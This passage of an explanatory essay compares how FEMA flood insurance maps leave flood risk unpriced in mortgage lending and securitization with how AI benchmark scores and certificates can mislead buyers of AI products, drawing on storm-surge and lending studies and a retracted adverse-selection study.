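# Flood Maps in Mortgage Lending and Benchmarks in AI Certification: When an Official Measure Leaves Risk Unpriced

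## How flood maps and AI test scores come to stand for risk

A flood insurance map, officially a Flood Insurance Rate Map, divides land in the United States into zones by the yearly chance of flooding. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws the maps, and mortgage lenders use them to decide which borrowers must buy flood insurance. Lenders then sell many of those mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that pool the loans and guarantee investors against default. Economists disagree about whether lenders know about the flood risk that the maps leave out, whether anybody charges for it, and whether it ends up with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

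Artificial intelligence now has official-looking measures too. Developers, the companies that train AI models, publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and auditors issue certificates. Software firms build products on the models and sell them to hospitals, banks and public offices, many of which can't test a model in depth and so rely on the scores and certificates. Whether buyers of AI can learn anything from the mortgage record depends on how each market works, so it helps to follow one loan and then one model from start to finish.

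### The map and its line

The most important line on the map is the boundary of what FEMA calls the Special Flood Hazard Area, referred to here as the mapped flood zone. FEMA's *Flood Zones* defines it as the land that would be covered by a flood with a 1% chance of being equaled or exceeded in any given year. This is the "100-year flood", a misleading name because two can occur in consecutive years. The map also marks a band of moderate hazard between the zone and the limit of the flood with a 0.2% yearly chance. Land above that limit counts as minimal hazard. The insurance requirement does not take into account these differences in risk outside the zone.

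Congress set up the federal flood insurance program in 1968 without that requirement, and found that few people bought the insurance. The Flood Disaster Protection Act of 1973 made the purchase compulsory, in the words of the U.S. Code, for owners "assisted by Federal programs or by federally supervised, regulated, or insured agencies" in acquiring or improving property in the zone. In practice, that covers nearly every mortgage there. The program still depends on periodic extensions, and the latest runs out on December 11, 2026, according to NAHB's *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026).

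FEMA designed the maps to run this program. Craig (2022), in *An Overview of Flood Risk to the Housing Finance Ecosystem*, argues that they became the standard for the whole housing market because the insurance requirement depends on them, not because they are the best maps available. Craig, an economist at the US housing department, lists several weaknesses. Many maps use old data or methods, some rural areas have no map, and the maps omit flooding from heavy rain that never reaches a river. Local officials, who have an interest in keeping property values up, also help revise the maps. In *Flood Damage and Federally Backed Mortgages in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that 40% to 50% of expected flood damage to mortgaged homes falls outside the line.

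Even a perfect map would have a problem at the line, though, because the chance of flooding is continuous and the requirement is not. If a house has a yearly chance p of flooding, and the chance stays the same and each year is independent of the last, then the chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage is 1 − (1 − p)^30. For a 1% yearly chance that gives 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%, the figure that also appears in CBO's *Communities at Risk of Flooding* (2023). Four houses show what the line does:

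| Yearly chance of flooding | Chance of at least one flood in 30 years | Insurance requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 71% | Applies in full |
| 1% | 26% | Applies in full |
| 0.9% | 24% | None |
| 0.2% | 6% | None |

The houses at 1% and 0.9% differ by about two percentage points over the life of the loan, and one owner must insure while the other need not. Meanwhile the house at 4% is almost three times as likely to flood as the house at 1%, and the same rule covers both. (Premiums can differ between them. The duty to insure doesn't.)

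Drawing a line on a flood map is reasonable, because a loan officer needs a yes or a no. It becomes a problem if people take "no insurance required" to mean "no flood risk", as Craig thinks many do. He cites a study of government-insured mortgages in Florida and North Carolina, which found that flood insurance purchases dropped steeply just outside the flood zone. In North Carolina, about 1% of homes outside the zone had flood insurance, compared with roughly half of those inside it on the study's stricter count.

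Risk also falls with distance from the water, so some of that drop would happen even without the line. Better evidence comes from *Flood Risk and Flood Insurance* (2025) in Liberty Street Economics, by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After controlling for local measures of flood risk, they still found that a property outside the zone was 15 percentage points less likely to have flood insurance. The line itself therefore seems to matter, but the comparison can't show why. Some households outside the zone presumably believe they are safe, while others may know the risk and prefer not to pay the premium.

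The limit of the flood insurance requirement is a political choice and may change. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, recommended that Congress require more at-risk homes to carry flood insurance (Walton, 2026, *Federal Water Tap, October 5, 2026*).

### One mortgage, from the closing to the flood

In an invented example, a couple buys a house near the coast for $400,000. They put down $80,000 and borrow $320,000 over 30 years. The house has a 0.9% yearly chance of flooding. The lender checks the flood insurance map and finds that the house is outside the mapped flood zone.

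If the house had stood inside the flood zone, the U.S. Code would have barred a regulated lender from making the loan unless flood insurance covered the building for the whole term. The policy must equal at least the outstanding balance or the most that the federal program will sell, whichever is less. For a house, the program's limit is $250,000. The lender must also give the borrower a written notice that includes a description of the purchase requirement. If the policy lapses, the lender or the servicer (the company that collects the monthly payments) must tell the borrower. If there is still no new policy after 45 days, the lender or servicer buys one and may charge the borrower for it. These rules apply even if FEMA redraws the map during the loan and only then places the house in the zone. For loans made since September 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must also make sure that the loans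 they buy have the insurance.

Borrower and lender can also jointly ask FEMA to review whether the building is in the zone. If FEMA issues a letter finding that it is outside, the obligation to insure ends for the period stated in the letter.

None of this touches the couple. They could buy flood insurance voluntarily and, like most people in their position, they don't.

The lender now sells the loan to Fannie Mae, which securitizes it by pooling it with many others and selling investors bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. Fannie Mae promises to pay the bondholders even if the borrowers don't pay, and it charges the lender a guarantee fee for taking on that risk. The lender recovers the fee through the couple's interest rate.

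CBO found that these fees do not vary with flood risk, so the couple pay the same fee as a couple with identical finances and a house on a hill. Fannie Mae may still be collecting something for floods. CBO notes that, to the extent that floods already cause defaults, they are part of the mortgage programs' average losses. If the fees cover those average losses, borrowers on hills are paying for some of the flood losses on houses near the sea. The flood risk of a particular house can therefore be unpriced even when the total is priced, and much of the dispute over "unpriced" flood risk depends on which of the two people mean.

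Three years later a storm floods the house and does $120,000 of damage. Before the storm the house was still worth $400,000 and the couple owed about $310,000, so they had $90,000 of equity. The damaged house is worth $280,000, which is $30,000 less than the debt.

If the couple repair the house and keep paying the mortgage, they bear the whole $120,000 and nobody further along the chain loses anything. Federal aid would help only a little. By Craig's account, FEMA's grants to households stop at just over $30,000 and have averaged closer to $5,500, and the couple would have to repay any government disaster loan. Flood losses often end this way. The New York Fed economists calculated that floods did nearly $144 billion of direct property damage between 2010 and 2023, and that the federal insurance program paid out about $50 billion, or 35% of it.

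If they stop paying instead, they lose the house and their $90,000 with it. Fannie Mae loses the other $30,000, plus the missed interest and the cost of foreclosing. In either case the household takes the first loss, and the guarantor takes any loss beyond the household's equity. A smaller down payment therefore exposes the guarantor sooner. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, estimated that over 400,000 homes in the southern states it studied may be underinsured for floods. Its *Flood Risk and the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that borrowers in the flood-prone inland areas had lower incomes and had made smaller down payments than those elsewhere.

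The original lender loses nothing, because it has sold the loan and Fannie Mae's terms don't require flood insurance outside the mapped flood zone. If the house were inside the zone, even by a few yards, an insurer would pay for most of the damage. If the servicer had let the policy lapse and the couple then defaulted, CBO says the servicer would be liable.

Fannie Mae, too, can pass part of its $30,000 default loss to private investors, through securities called credit risk transfers. Holders of these securities earn interest but lose principal if enough borrowers default.

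Holders of the ordinary guaranteed bonds, by contrast, are protected against default, so a flood can hurt them only by returning their principal earlier than they expected. Craig describes a study of Fannie Mae loans after Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. Among homes in the mapped flood zone, which the researchers assumed to be insured, owners of damaged homes were about twice as likely to pay off the mortgage early as owners of undamaged ones. Outside the zone, worse damage went with more loan modifications and more serious delinquency. The assumption is crude, since many homes in the zone have no policy and some outside it do, but Craig thinks the errors make the benefit of insurance look smaller than it is. For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, the investors who stand to lose from a default are those in credit risk transfers, so claims that flood risk is "spreading to bond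 investors" usually need checking.

That leaves the taxpayer, because the government has controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since September 2008 and the Treasury holds ownership rights to most of their stock. CBO therefore treats the Treasury as effectively covering the cost when their mortgages do badly. This won't change soon. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined tackling the ownership structure over the next year or the year after (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*).

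*The Effects of Flood Damage on the Subsidy Cost*, by CBO economists Herrnstadt and Yoo (2024), estimates how much expected flood damage adds to the cost of federally backed mortgages. National Mortgage News reported the 2024 figure as $275 million, with the riskiest quarter of census tracts accounting for around 90% of the cost nationwide. The figure would reach $395 million by 2053, according to Insurance Journal's *CBO Says Mortgage Subsidy Cost from Flood Damage to Hit $395M* (2024). CBO estimates the expected damage to the homes themselves at $9.4 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because one number is a budget cost and the other is physical damage, insured or not. But the gap is so wide that households and insurers almost certainly absorb most flood losses, while federal guarantors bear a small share, concentrated in a few places.

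### One AI model, from developer to deployer

In a hypothetical AI example, a developer trains a general-purpose language model and releases it with a table of benchmark scores, including 92% on a set of medical exam questions. A software vendor pays the developer for access, perhaps through a cloud company that resells it. The vendor writes instructions for the model, connects it to patient records and sells the result as a tool that reads referral letters and flags the urgent ones. A hospital buys a yearly subscription and becomes the deployer, the body that puts the model to use. The tool then fails to flag an urgent letter about a patient, who bought nothing and has probably never heard of the developer.

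The vendor sees the benchmark score at the start, when choosing a model, and may well repeat it in the sales pitch to the hospital. But the developer tested the model alone, on exam questions. The hospital bought the model combined with the vendor's instructions and uses it on letters that tired doctors wrote in a hurry. The vendor may also switch to a newer version of the model later. A score of 92% on the exam is some evidence about the tool, but the hospital can't work out from it how many urgent letters the tool will miss.

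A certificate usually comes later, when the hospital's purchasing staff ask the vendor for assurance. It is a statement by a body other than the user that a model, product or company meets a stated standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. An auditor who certifies the vendor against it has examined the vendor's procedures, such as those for assessing risks and assigning responsibility. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for reading referral letters, so a vendor can legitimately earn the certificate even if its tool is mediocre at reading them.

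Legal approval is a public authority's decision that a product may be sold or used. If the referral tool counts as a medical device in the United States, the vendor may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. Selling without a required approval is illegal, whereas a poor score or the lack of a certificate only makes it harder to find customers, unless a law or contract requires a certain score or a certificate.

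The flood insurance map combines the functions of a score, a certificate and a legal duty. An engineer's estimate of how far the water will reach serves as the score. The 1% line turns that estimate into a yes or a no, much as a certificate does, and the 1973 Act attaches a legal duty to the result. In AI, the three usually come from different bodies at different times and apply to different things: the developer's model, the vendor's management and the finished product. A buyer can easily mistake one for another.

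The sale also differs. When a lender sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae, Fannie Mae takes on most of the default risk for a fee. An AI developer usually keeps running its model and earning money from its use. No company routinely takes on the risk of AI products as Fannie Mae does for mortgages, so if the tool fails, who pays depends on the contracts between developer, vendor and hospital, on liability law, and on any insurance they hold.

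### Four questions

It is tempting to go straight from "the measure misses a lot of risk" to "somebody knowingly passed that risk to somebody else at the wrong price". Each part of that needs its own evidence. A lender can sell a flood-prone loan simply because it sells nearly all its loans. It can also know all about the flood risk and keep the loan. Adverse selection, where a seller with better information keeps the good risks and sells the bad ones, requires both the knowledge and the sorting. So there are four questions to ask of any case, in mortgages or in AI:

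1. **What does the measure leave out?** Answering this takes a second measurement of the same risk, such as a storm simulation to set against the flood insurance map, or a hospital's own results to set against a benchmark score.
2. **Who knew?** Researchers can seldom observe knowledge directly. They mostly infer it from behavior, for instance from lenders turning down more applications for houses that are outside the mapped flood zone but likely to flood, and behavior often has more than one explanation.
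3. **Who bears the loss after the sale?** For the couple's house the answer was the household first, then Fannie Mae and its credit risk transfer investors, with the Treasury behind them. For the referral tool it depends on documents that the patient will never see.
4. **Did any price move?** The price might be an interest rate, a guarantee fee, an insurance premium or a software subscription. A risk is unpriced only if the expected loss is missing from what the party bearing it receives, so the price to check is the one paid to that party.

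## Storm surge simulations compared with insurance maps, 2012 to 2018

The federal government has a second estimate of flood risk along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, besides the flood insurance map. The National Hurricane Center simulates storm surge, the sea water that a hurricane's winds push ashore, and emergency managers use the results to plan evacuations. *Coastal Flood Risk in the Mortgage Market* (Ouazad, 2020) matched those simulations to seven years of American mortgage lending. It found that lenders were making more than $50 billion of loans a year in places outside the mapped flood zone that a strong hurricane could flood.

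Describing this result as "$50 billion a year of unmapped flood risk" would be slightly inaccurate because of how the simulations work.

### From a hurricane to a water level

The simulations come from a computer model, SLOSH (Sea, Lake and Overland Surges from Hurricanes). According to the National Hurricane Center, SLOSH calculates a hurricane's winds from its air pressure, size, forward speed and track, then calculates how those winds move the sea over a grid that represents one stretch of coast, with its bays, water depths, roads and levees. The output is a water level for each cell of the grid. Ouazad cites a comparison with 570 measurements from past storms, in which the predictions came within 20% of the observed heights. The standard model leaves out rain, normal river flow and the waves on top of the surge.

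A single simulation is a poor guide for planning, because a small change in the storm's track can flood a different town. The National Hurricane Center therefore simulates many hypothetical storms, up to 100,000 for each grid in the current version, and combines the results in two stages, as its *National Storm Surge Risk Maps* explains. First, the modelers fix a storm's category, direction, speed and tide, and simulate it coming ashore on parallel tracks five to ten miles apart. For each grid cell, they keep the highest water level that any of the tracks produced. This composite is called a Maximum Envelope of Water, or MEOW. Second, they take all the MEOWs for one hurricane category and again keep the highest value in each cell, which gives the Maximum of the MEOWs, or MOM.

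The National Hurricane Center (2012) gave an example of a Category 3 hurricane that moves west-northwest at 15 miles an hour and arrives at high tide. The surge heights range from 4.8 to 13.8 feet, so the maximum envelope of water (MEOW) is 13.8 feet. The MEOWs for other directions and speeds range from 11.2 to 14.7 feet, so the maximum of the MEOWs (MOM) for Category 3 is 14.7 feet.

The National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Maximum of the Maximum (MOM)* describes a MOM as a worst case under "perfect" storm conditions. No real hurricane could produce all the flooding a MOM shows, since the water levels in two neighboring towns may come from different storms. Using the worst case is sensible for evacuations because evacuating a town unnecessarily is a much smaller mistake than failing to evacuate one that needed it.

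### Seven years of loans on two maps

Ouazad used the MOM for a Category 4 hurricane at high tide, in 35 grids between Maine and the Mexican border, and subtracted land height to get the depth of water above ground. In the main results, a surge area is one where the water is more than five feet deep. Ouazad chose high tide partly to compensate for SLOSH's fixed sea level, which omits the extra surge that rising seas should bring. Ouazad then compared the surge areas with FEMA's flood maps as they stood in 2017.

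The loan data come from records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. These give the amount of each loan, the census tract of the house (roughly a neighborhood), and whether the lender sold the loan to a government-backed agency, meaning Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Ginnie Mae or Farmer Mac.

| | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mortgage lending | $2,135bn | $1,386bn | $2,181bn | $1,930bn | $1,993bn |
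| Lending in surge areas | $210bn (9.8%) | $151bn (10.9%) | $225bn (10.3%) | $211bn (10.9%) | $249bn (12.5%) |
| Lending in mapped flood zones | $197bn (9.2%) | $134bn (9.7%) | $207bn (9.5%) | $190bn (9.9%) | $198bn (9.9%) |
| Surge areas' share of agency loans | 8.6% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| Mapped flood zones' share of agency loans | 9.2% | 9.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Between 2012 and 2018, lending in storm surge areas grew by more than 18%, while total mortgage lending shrank. Lending in the mapped flood zones barely changed. Ouazad concludes that the mortgage market's exposure to hurricanes was rising sharply, and that anyone who watched only the insurance maps would have missed the increase.

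The rise looks less steady year by year. The surge areas' share went up to 10.6% in 2013, then stayed between 10.3% and 10.9% until 2017. More than half of the increase came in 2018. Ouazad suspects that changes in reporting requirements explain some of the fall in total lending, and points out that they would have affected surge areas as well. But the effect may not have been equal in surge areas and elsewhere. Data for 2019, which were not yet available, might have settled the question.

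Loans in surge areas were, if anything, less likely than other loans to reach an agency, even though they made up a growing share of the loans that agencies took (11.0% by 2018). The same table shows that agencies took about $131 billion of loans in surge areas in 2012, or 62% of lending there, and $121 billion in 2018, or 49%. Across the whole country the proportions were about 72% and 55%. These shares of lending are rough because the records count some sales separately from new loans. The growing share of surge-area loans therefore doesn't show that lenders were unloading their riskiest coastal mortgages. One likely reason fewer of these loans reached an agency is that coastal houses are expensive, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can't buy loans above the conforming loan limit. Studies that compare similar loans on either side of that limit are better suited to testing whether lenders sell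 flood-prone loans on purpose.

The mapped-zone figures are also odd because the zones' share of agency loans equals their share of all lending, to within rounding, in all seven years. That looks more like a product of the calculation than a fact about lenders, so the contrast between the bottom two rows of the table shouldn't carry much weight.

The $50 billion is a separate result and cannot be found by subtracting one row from another, which would give $13 billion for 2012, because the two areas overlap only in part. The mapped flood zones include the banks of inland rivers, which no surge will reach, and the surge areas include plenty of coastal land that the maps leave out, much of it in New Orleans. A Category 4 surge would cover the whole metropolitan area except the north, to a depth of more than 22 feet in places. FEMA's zone in 2017 was much smaller, partly because FEMA treated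 the city of Kenner as safe behind its levee and partly because some stretches had no map.

Ouazad also looked at who borrows in surge areas, using a second set of records that covers about three quarters of the market. In 2016, interest-only loans made up 10.2% of lending there and 2.3% elsewhere. Borrowers with these loans pay off no debt at first, so they have less equity when a flood comes. The shares had been much closer in 2006, before the housing crash, at 25.5% and 24.1%. People in surge areas also had slightly lower incomes and were more often Black (20.3% against 13.2%), but those figures cover all residents, including renters, so they are weak evidence about mortgage borrowers.

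### A worst case and a 1% line

The study can't show how many of the houses behind the $50 billion have a flood risk comparable to that inside the mapped flood zone, because a MOM has no probability attached. *Two Coastal Flood Maps*, a fact sheet by FEMA, the Army Corps of Engineers and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, explains how the maps differ. Both cover storm surge, but the insurance map shows how far the flood with a 1% yearly chance would reach, while the surge map shows how far the water could reach in a hurricane of a given category, however unlikely that hurricane is.

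FEMA simulates hurricanes too, so both sides of Ouazad's comparison involve physical modeling. FEMA's *Guidance for Flood Risk Analysis and Mapping* (2023) describes its preferred method. Analysts begin with the hurricanes on record around the study area and estimate how often storms of each strength, size, speed and direction arrive. They then build artificial storms from combinations of these values. Six values for each of four features make 1,296 storms, and if each storm has to come ashore on ten different tracks, that makes almost 13,000 runs of several hours each. A newer way of choosing the storms cuts the work by about 90%. The procedure resembles the Hurricane Center's up to this point, but FEMA's analysts also give every storm a yearly rate of occurrence, and they use these rates to find the water level that the sea has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding each year.

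A made-up stretch of coast shows how far apart the two methods can end up. Suppose only four kinds of hurricane ever reach it.

| Surge height | Storms per year | Storms per year this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 18 feet | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 12 feet | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 8 feet | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 4 feet | 0.020 | 0.030 |

FEMA's analysts start with the highest surge and add up the rates until they reach 0.01 a year, at 8 feet. The worst-case method ignores the rates and uses the highest surge, 18 feet. Only the two highest surges would reach a house on land 10 feet above the sea. Their combined rate is 0.004 a year, so the house is outside the mapped flood zone. In the worst case it stands in 8 feet of water, so it is inside the surge area. Both maps are right about this house, which has about an 11% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage. That is less than half the 26% chance for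 a house at the edge of the flood zone, but most people would still want to know about it.

The $50 billion must include many houses like this one, some with far less risk and some with more than the map shows. Five feet of simulated surge counts the same in Louisiana, where a Category 4 hurricane is a real possibility, as in New England, where one is extremely unlikely.

The geographic units also make the result less precise. For the ZIP-code part of the study, Ouazad counted a whole ZIP code as exposed if the deepest cell anywhere in it had more than five feet of surge, so one low-lying marina could be enough. The dollar totals use census tracts, which are usually smaller, and the paper gives no separate rule for them. But one result suggests that the tract totals may have a similar problem. When Ouazad raised the threshold to more than 20 feet of surge, $133 billion of the $249 billion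 for 2018 remained. Twenty feet of water would reach the upper floor of most houses, and it is hard to believe that more than half of all surge-area lending was for houses facing that. More probably, the depth at the deepest spot was applied to the whole area around it. The Hurricane Center warns users of its current maps to apply them to a city or community, not to a single plot of land.

The insurance maps still have faults. FEMA's *Joint Probability Optimal Sampling Method for Tropical Storm Surge Frequency Analysis* (2012) shows that surge probabilities were already central to its coastal studies when Ouazad's data begin, but a map in force that year could rest on a much older study. Newer studies have faults too. In Palm Beach County's *Deliverable 5.1 Storm Surge Wave Model and Flood Map Evaluation Technical Memorandum*, reviewers found that FEMA had modeled the northern part of the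 county on too coarse a grid to simulate storms there accurately. Ouazad's main reason for preferring SLOSH also still holds: the insurance maps depend partly on whether a town chose to join the federal insurance program, and SLOSH's results don't.

Ouazad cites an estimate that three quarters of the houses damaged in Hurricane Harvey, and half of the New York City buildings that Hurricane Sandy affected in 2012, were outside the mapped flood zone. Actual floods are more persuasive evidence than a worst case. But Harvey's rainfall was far rarer than a 1% event in much of Houston, so even a perfect map would have left many of those houses outside the zone.

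### What buyers paid for the houses

A house exposed to flooding is not necessarily mispriced, because buyers may already pay less for it, whatever the map shows. Ouazad used the ratio of house prices to rents to test whether they do. In the simplest model of property values, a house is worth its yearly rent divided by the difference between the return that buyers require and the growth they expect in rents. With a required return of 7% and expected growth of 2%, a house sells for 20 times its rent. If buyers come to expect growth of only 1%, it sells for about 17 times its rent, even though a tenant pays the same as before. A falling ratio therefore suggests that buyers have become more pessimistic about the future of a place that is still pleasant to live in.

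Between 2012 and 2018, the ratio fell in surge areas relative to the national trend, while rents there kept pace with the rest of the country. Ouazad takes this as a sign that buyers saw risk in surge areas that the insurance maps don't capture. If so, prices reflected at least some of the risk outside the mapped flood zone.

This is suggestive, but the ratio rose in the mapped flood zones, where lenders have to tell borrowers about the flood risk and require insurance. If fear of floods was driving prices, the ratio should have fallen there too, so something else about big coastal cities may have been responsible. The test also uses different areas from the lending figures: 967 ZIP codes with a maximum surge above 15 feet, and 339 ZIP codes with more than half their land in the mapped flood zone. Even where the ratio fell, the test doesn't show whether it fell enough to reflect the flood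 risk.

The economist Benjamin Keys describes a tighter comparison in a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2025). He and Philip Mulder compared Florida housing markets within a mile of the coast that were more or less exposed to sea level rise because of their elevation. From 2013 on, home sales in the more exposed markets fell behind. Prices followed slowly because sellers there kept asking as much as sellers in safer markets and let their houses sit unsold. Using a model fitted to these data, Keys and Mulder estimate that by 2019 buyers wanted a 6.7% discount to accept the risk. Sea level rise is a different hazard from hurricane surge, but if sellers can hold up prices for years, price data from 2012 to 2018 will understate how worried buyers were.

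National evidence indicates that home prices reflect too little of the flood risk. Hino and Burke (2021), in *The Effect of Information about Climate Risk on Property Values*, used two decades of home sales to measure how much less people pay for a house because it is in a mapped flood zone, and compared that discount with the cost of insuring the house. For example, if buyers discount the future at 5%, a house that costs $1,500 a year more to insure should sell for about $30,000 less. Actual discounts were too small, leaving floodplain homes overvalued by almost $44 billion in total, according to SIEPR's *Research reveals homes in floodplains are overvalued by nearly $44 billion*. These homes are inside mapped flood zones, where the risk is public, so publishing a map isn't enough to get the risk into the price. Requiring sellers to disclose the risk may help. Some states require detailed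 flood disclosures and others require none, and most states that require them let the seller wait until the contract is signed.

A later nationwide estimate, from 2023, covers homes inside and outside the mapped flood zone. It puts their total overvaluation at $187 billion, with a range of $121 billion to $237 billion depending on how heavily future losses are discounted. The estimate is based on the expected flood damage to each house from 2020 to 2050, including the effects of climate change. Homes outside the zone account for 69% of the total. That leaves about $58 billion inside it, which is fairly close to Hino and Burke's number given how differently the two estimates measure overvaluation. Just 11% of the exposed homes account for 80% of the overvaluation, and more than half of the exposed homes are overvalued by less than 1%.

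The main calculation behind the 69% assumes that homes outside the zone sell at no flood discount, which Ouazad's price-to-rent test calls into question. When the researchers allowed for discounts outside the zone, total overvaluation fell by only 2% to 22%. This is fairly strong evidence that many buyers outside the zone pay too much. Lenders may still be charging enough, because an overpriced house with a large down payment can be good security for a loan.

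The flood model matters a great deal. The expected damage for all of those houses comes from First Street, an organization that sells and publishes flood estimates for individual properties. The best-known comparison of mortgages inside and outside the zone also comes from First Street.

### Inland floods and the second opinion

In January 2025, the CFPB compared FEMA's maps with First Street's Flood Factor, a score from 1 to 10 based on how likely water is to reach a building and how deep it would be. Unlike SLOSH, the score covers flooding from rain and rivers as well as from the sea. The comparison covered 7.8 million approved applications for home purchase loans in the southern states from 2018 to 2022.

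| High-risk loans in | By FEMA's map | By Flood Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Inland counties | 143,797 | 351,468 |
| Coastal counties | 450,670 | 484,824 |

First Street puts 2.4 times as many inland properties at high risk as FEMA does. On the coast the difference is about 8%, and inland counties account for around six sevenths of the total gap. Ouazad's study uses a surge simulation, which can detect missing risk only near the sea, where the insurance maps come closest to First Street's count. Similar totals can still hide disagreement about which houses are at risk. If First Street is right, most of the unmapped flood risk is along streams and in places where heavy rain collects, and is not caused by storm surge.

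The two columns use slightly different standards, since FEMA's counts every house in the 1% zone and the other counts every house with a Flood Factor above 5. When the CFPB applied a 1% yearly chance of flooding to both, the overall gap was wider. About 14% of applications met that standard under First Street's model and about 8% under FEMA's map, compared with roughly 11% and 8% under the table's standards.

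The CFPB used figures like these to estimate that around 440,000 homes, or 6% of its sample, are underinsured. It assumed that every house inside the zone carries the most insurance the federal program sells, rather than counting actual policies. This overstates coverage inside the zone, while some owners outside it buy insurance without having to. The estimate is best read as a rough count of houses that are at serious risk, according to one respected model, and that no rule requires anyone to insure.

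The CFPB also compared First Street's model with a third measure, FEMA's National Risk Index, and the results differed by region. First Street's model shows more flood risk than the index in south Florida and Louisiana, and less in part of Maryland near the Chesapeake Bay. The index works by county and census tract, so the two can't be compared house by house. The CFPB's economists warn that other models might reveal still other gaps. First Street's model reproduces the extent of past floods well, with a match of about 87% in one set of tests, but accuracy is harder to achieve for a single house, where a doorstep a foot higher can decide whether there is any damage. Private companies have their own detailed models but mostly don't open them to researchers, so there is little public evidence on how often two independent models agree about an address.

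First Street's estimates were well above FEMA's in places such as the mountains of Appalachia. Hurricane Helene hit western North Carolina in September 2024, and the CFPB cites it as an illustration of the problem. The storm is some evidence for First Street's estimates, but a single storm can't validate a national model.

That same month, Zillow, the largest American property website, began showing First Street's scores for floods and other hazards next to its listings. Fortune (2024) reported that almost 13% of the homes newly listed that August had a major flood risk by First Street's measure. In November 2025, Zillow removed the scores from more than a million listings. The California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which runs a database of homes for sale that agents share, had complained that the flood estimates were inaccurate, and agents said the scores put off buyers, according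 to RISMedia (2025). Zillow said it made the change because listing services have varying requirements. The California service told reporters that it had made no new rule, according to Real Estate News' *Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?* (2025). Zillow's listings now link to First Street's website, where the scores are still available.

First Street's founder, Matthew Eby, responded that the company's data had proved highly accurate in the 2025 Los Angeles fires, according to USC Dornsife, which added that Zillow's main competitors were still displaying the scores. But fires don't test a flood model, and the listing service had an obvious interest in selling houses, so the dispute is very little help in judging who was right. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* reports that some homeowners protested about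 their scores and found no way to challenge them. Theirs was a better complaint, because FEMA's maps may be cruder than First Street's, but an owner who thinks FEMA has drawn the line in the wrong place can at least ask for a review.

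## Whether lenders sell flood risk to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

If a lender knows that a house outside the mapped flood zone is likely to flood, it can keep the loan and bear the risk, or sell it to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac for the same guarantee fee as a loan on a safer house. Economists have spent several years looking in lending data for signs that lenders sell these riskier loans. The best-known study found a lot of this selling, but the journal retracted the study in 2025. The remaining evidence suggests a smaller effect. Lenders seem to notice flood risk outside the zone, and some sell slightly more of the loans exposed to it, but about the same proportion of flood-prone loans as of safe ones ends up with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

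### A hurricane and a loan limit

Besides the storm surge study, Ouazad wrote *Mortgage Finance and Climate Change* (2022) with Matthew Kahn, an economist at the University of Southern California. They reasoned that after a hurricane, lenders know more about which streets flood and how owners cope. If lenders then expect bigger losses, the right to sell a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at an unchanged fee becomes more valuable to them, so they should use it more often.

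Lenders can sell flood risk to Fannie Mae even if Fannie Mae knows about the risk, as long as it charges the same for both houses. In its annual filing for 2022, which Ouazad and Kahn (2023) quote, Fannie Mae said it believed that in most places few borrowers outside the mapped flood zone buy flood insurance, and that it expected the risk outside the zone to grow.

Lenders could sell a larger share of their flood-prone loans than of their safe ones for reasons unrelated to flooding, because the loans they sell differ from the ones they keep in many ways, such as the borrower's credit record. The two economists therefore compared loans on either side of the conforming loan limit. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can buy a loan at the limit but not one above it, which is called a jumbo loan. The lender has to keep a jumbo loan or find a private buyer, who can refuse it or pay less. Borrowers slightly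 below and slightly above the limit should otherwise be much alike. If lenders become pickier after a hurricane about loans above the limit but not about loans below it, the likely reason is that they can sell the loans below it to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Suppose that before a hurricane, lenders in the damaged area approve 80% of applications just below the limit and 75% just above it, a gap of 5 percentage points. Afterwards they approve 78% and 67%, so the gap widens by 6 points to 11. Over the same years, the gap widens by 1 point in places the hurricane missed, perhaps because lenders everywhere have become less willing to make jumbo loans. Subtracting that 1 point leaves 5 points as the estimated effect of the hurricane.

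Ouazad and Kahn ran this comparison for 15 of the most destructive hurricanes between 2004 and 2012, following lending for four years before and after each one. They reported that the gap in approvals widened substantially in the first three years after a hurricane, then narrowed again. Among the loans lenders made, the gap in the share they securitized grew most in the third and fourth years. If these results were right, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were taking on a lot of risk that lenders had learned to avoid.

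One weakness of the design is that people can choose how much to borrow. A couple who need $10,000 more than the limit can often add another $10,000 to the down payment instead, and after a hurricane a nervous lender may suggest it. The loan then falls below the limit, and the records show one more loan that the lender can sell. But the larger down payment means Fannie Mae gets a loan with more equity behind it, so the lender isn't really dumping risk.

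### The wrong limit for Collier County

LaCour-Little, Pavlov and Wachter (2022), in *Adverse Selection and Climate Risk*, reran the study with the original data and code and then rebuilt it from scratch. They reported two errors. Fannie Mae sponsored their work, and LaCour-Little was a senior director of economics there. The company had reasons to want either answer, since it would want to know if lenders were selling it bad loans but would not want to hear that its fees encourage them to. They also published their data and code, so the sponsorship matters less than whether the corrections are right.

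The limit varies by county and year, but the original data had only two limits for each year, a standard one and a high one. For 2012, the data listed every county at either $417,000 or $625,500. Collier County, Florida, was listed at $625,500, though its true limit was $448,500. The test uses loans close to the limit, and every Collier County loan within 10% of $625,500 was far too big for Fannie Mae to buy, so the study compared jumbo loans there with slightly larger jumbo loans.

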